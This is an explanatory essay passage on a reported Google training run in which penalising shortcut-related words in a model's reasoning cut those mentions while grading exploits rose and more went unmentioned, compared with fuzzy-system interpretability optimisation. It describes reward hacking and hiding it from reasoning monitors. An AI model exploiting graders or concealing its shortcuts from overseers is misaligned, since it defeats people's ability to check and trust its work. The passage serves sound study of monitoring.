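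Training can make this worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means exploiting a weakness in how a task is graded instead of doing the task. According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning during training. Yet signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

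If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, would become 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone who relied on the written reasoning would miss about four times as many as before. If that person counted only the mentioned shortcuts, the penalty would seem to be working, because the count would fall from 89 to 80.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grading process. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty on the text caused the drop. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

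The result resembles what happened when fuzzy systems researchers had programs minimise an interpretability index. In both cases, training improved something people could observe, but not what they cared about. The program that minimised the number of rules and conditions produced "the room is uncomfortable (weight 0.5)", which improved its score but was less informative. The penalised model took more shortcuts, although it mentioned them less often.

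The comparison is loose, because a fuzzy system computes its output from its rules, and changing a rule usually changes what the system does. A language model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still give the same answer, and nobody can recalculate that answer from the written reasoning alone, as they could from a fuzzy system's rules and curves. The aims also differed. Fuzzy researchers optimised the index to make the rules readable, whereas Google's penalty was meant to stop shortcuts and affected the text by accident. A closer fuzzy equivalent would be to penalise a program whenever a rule looked wrong to a reviewer, without checking what the whole system did.

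Google cites the episode to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That removes one source of pressure, but a model may still be able to control what its reasoning reveals. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling its written reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.
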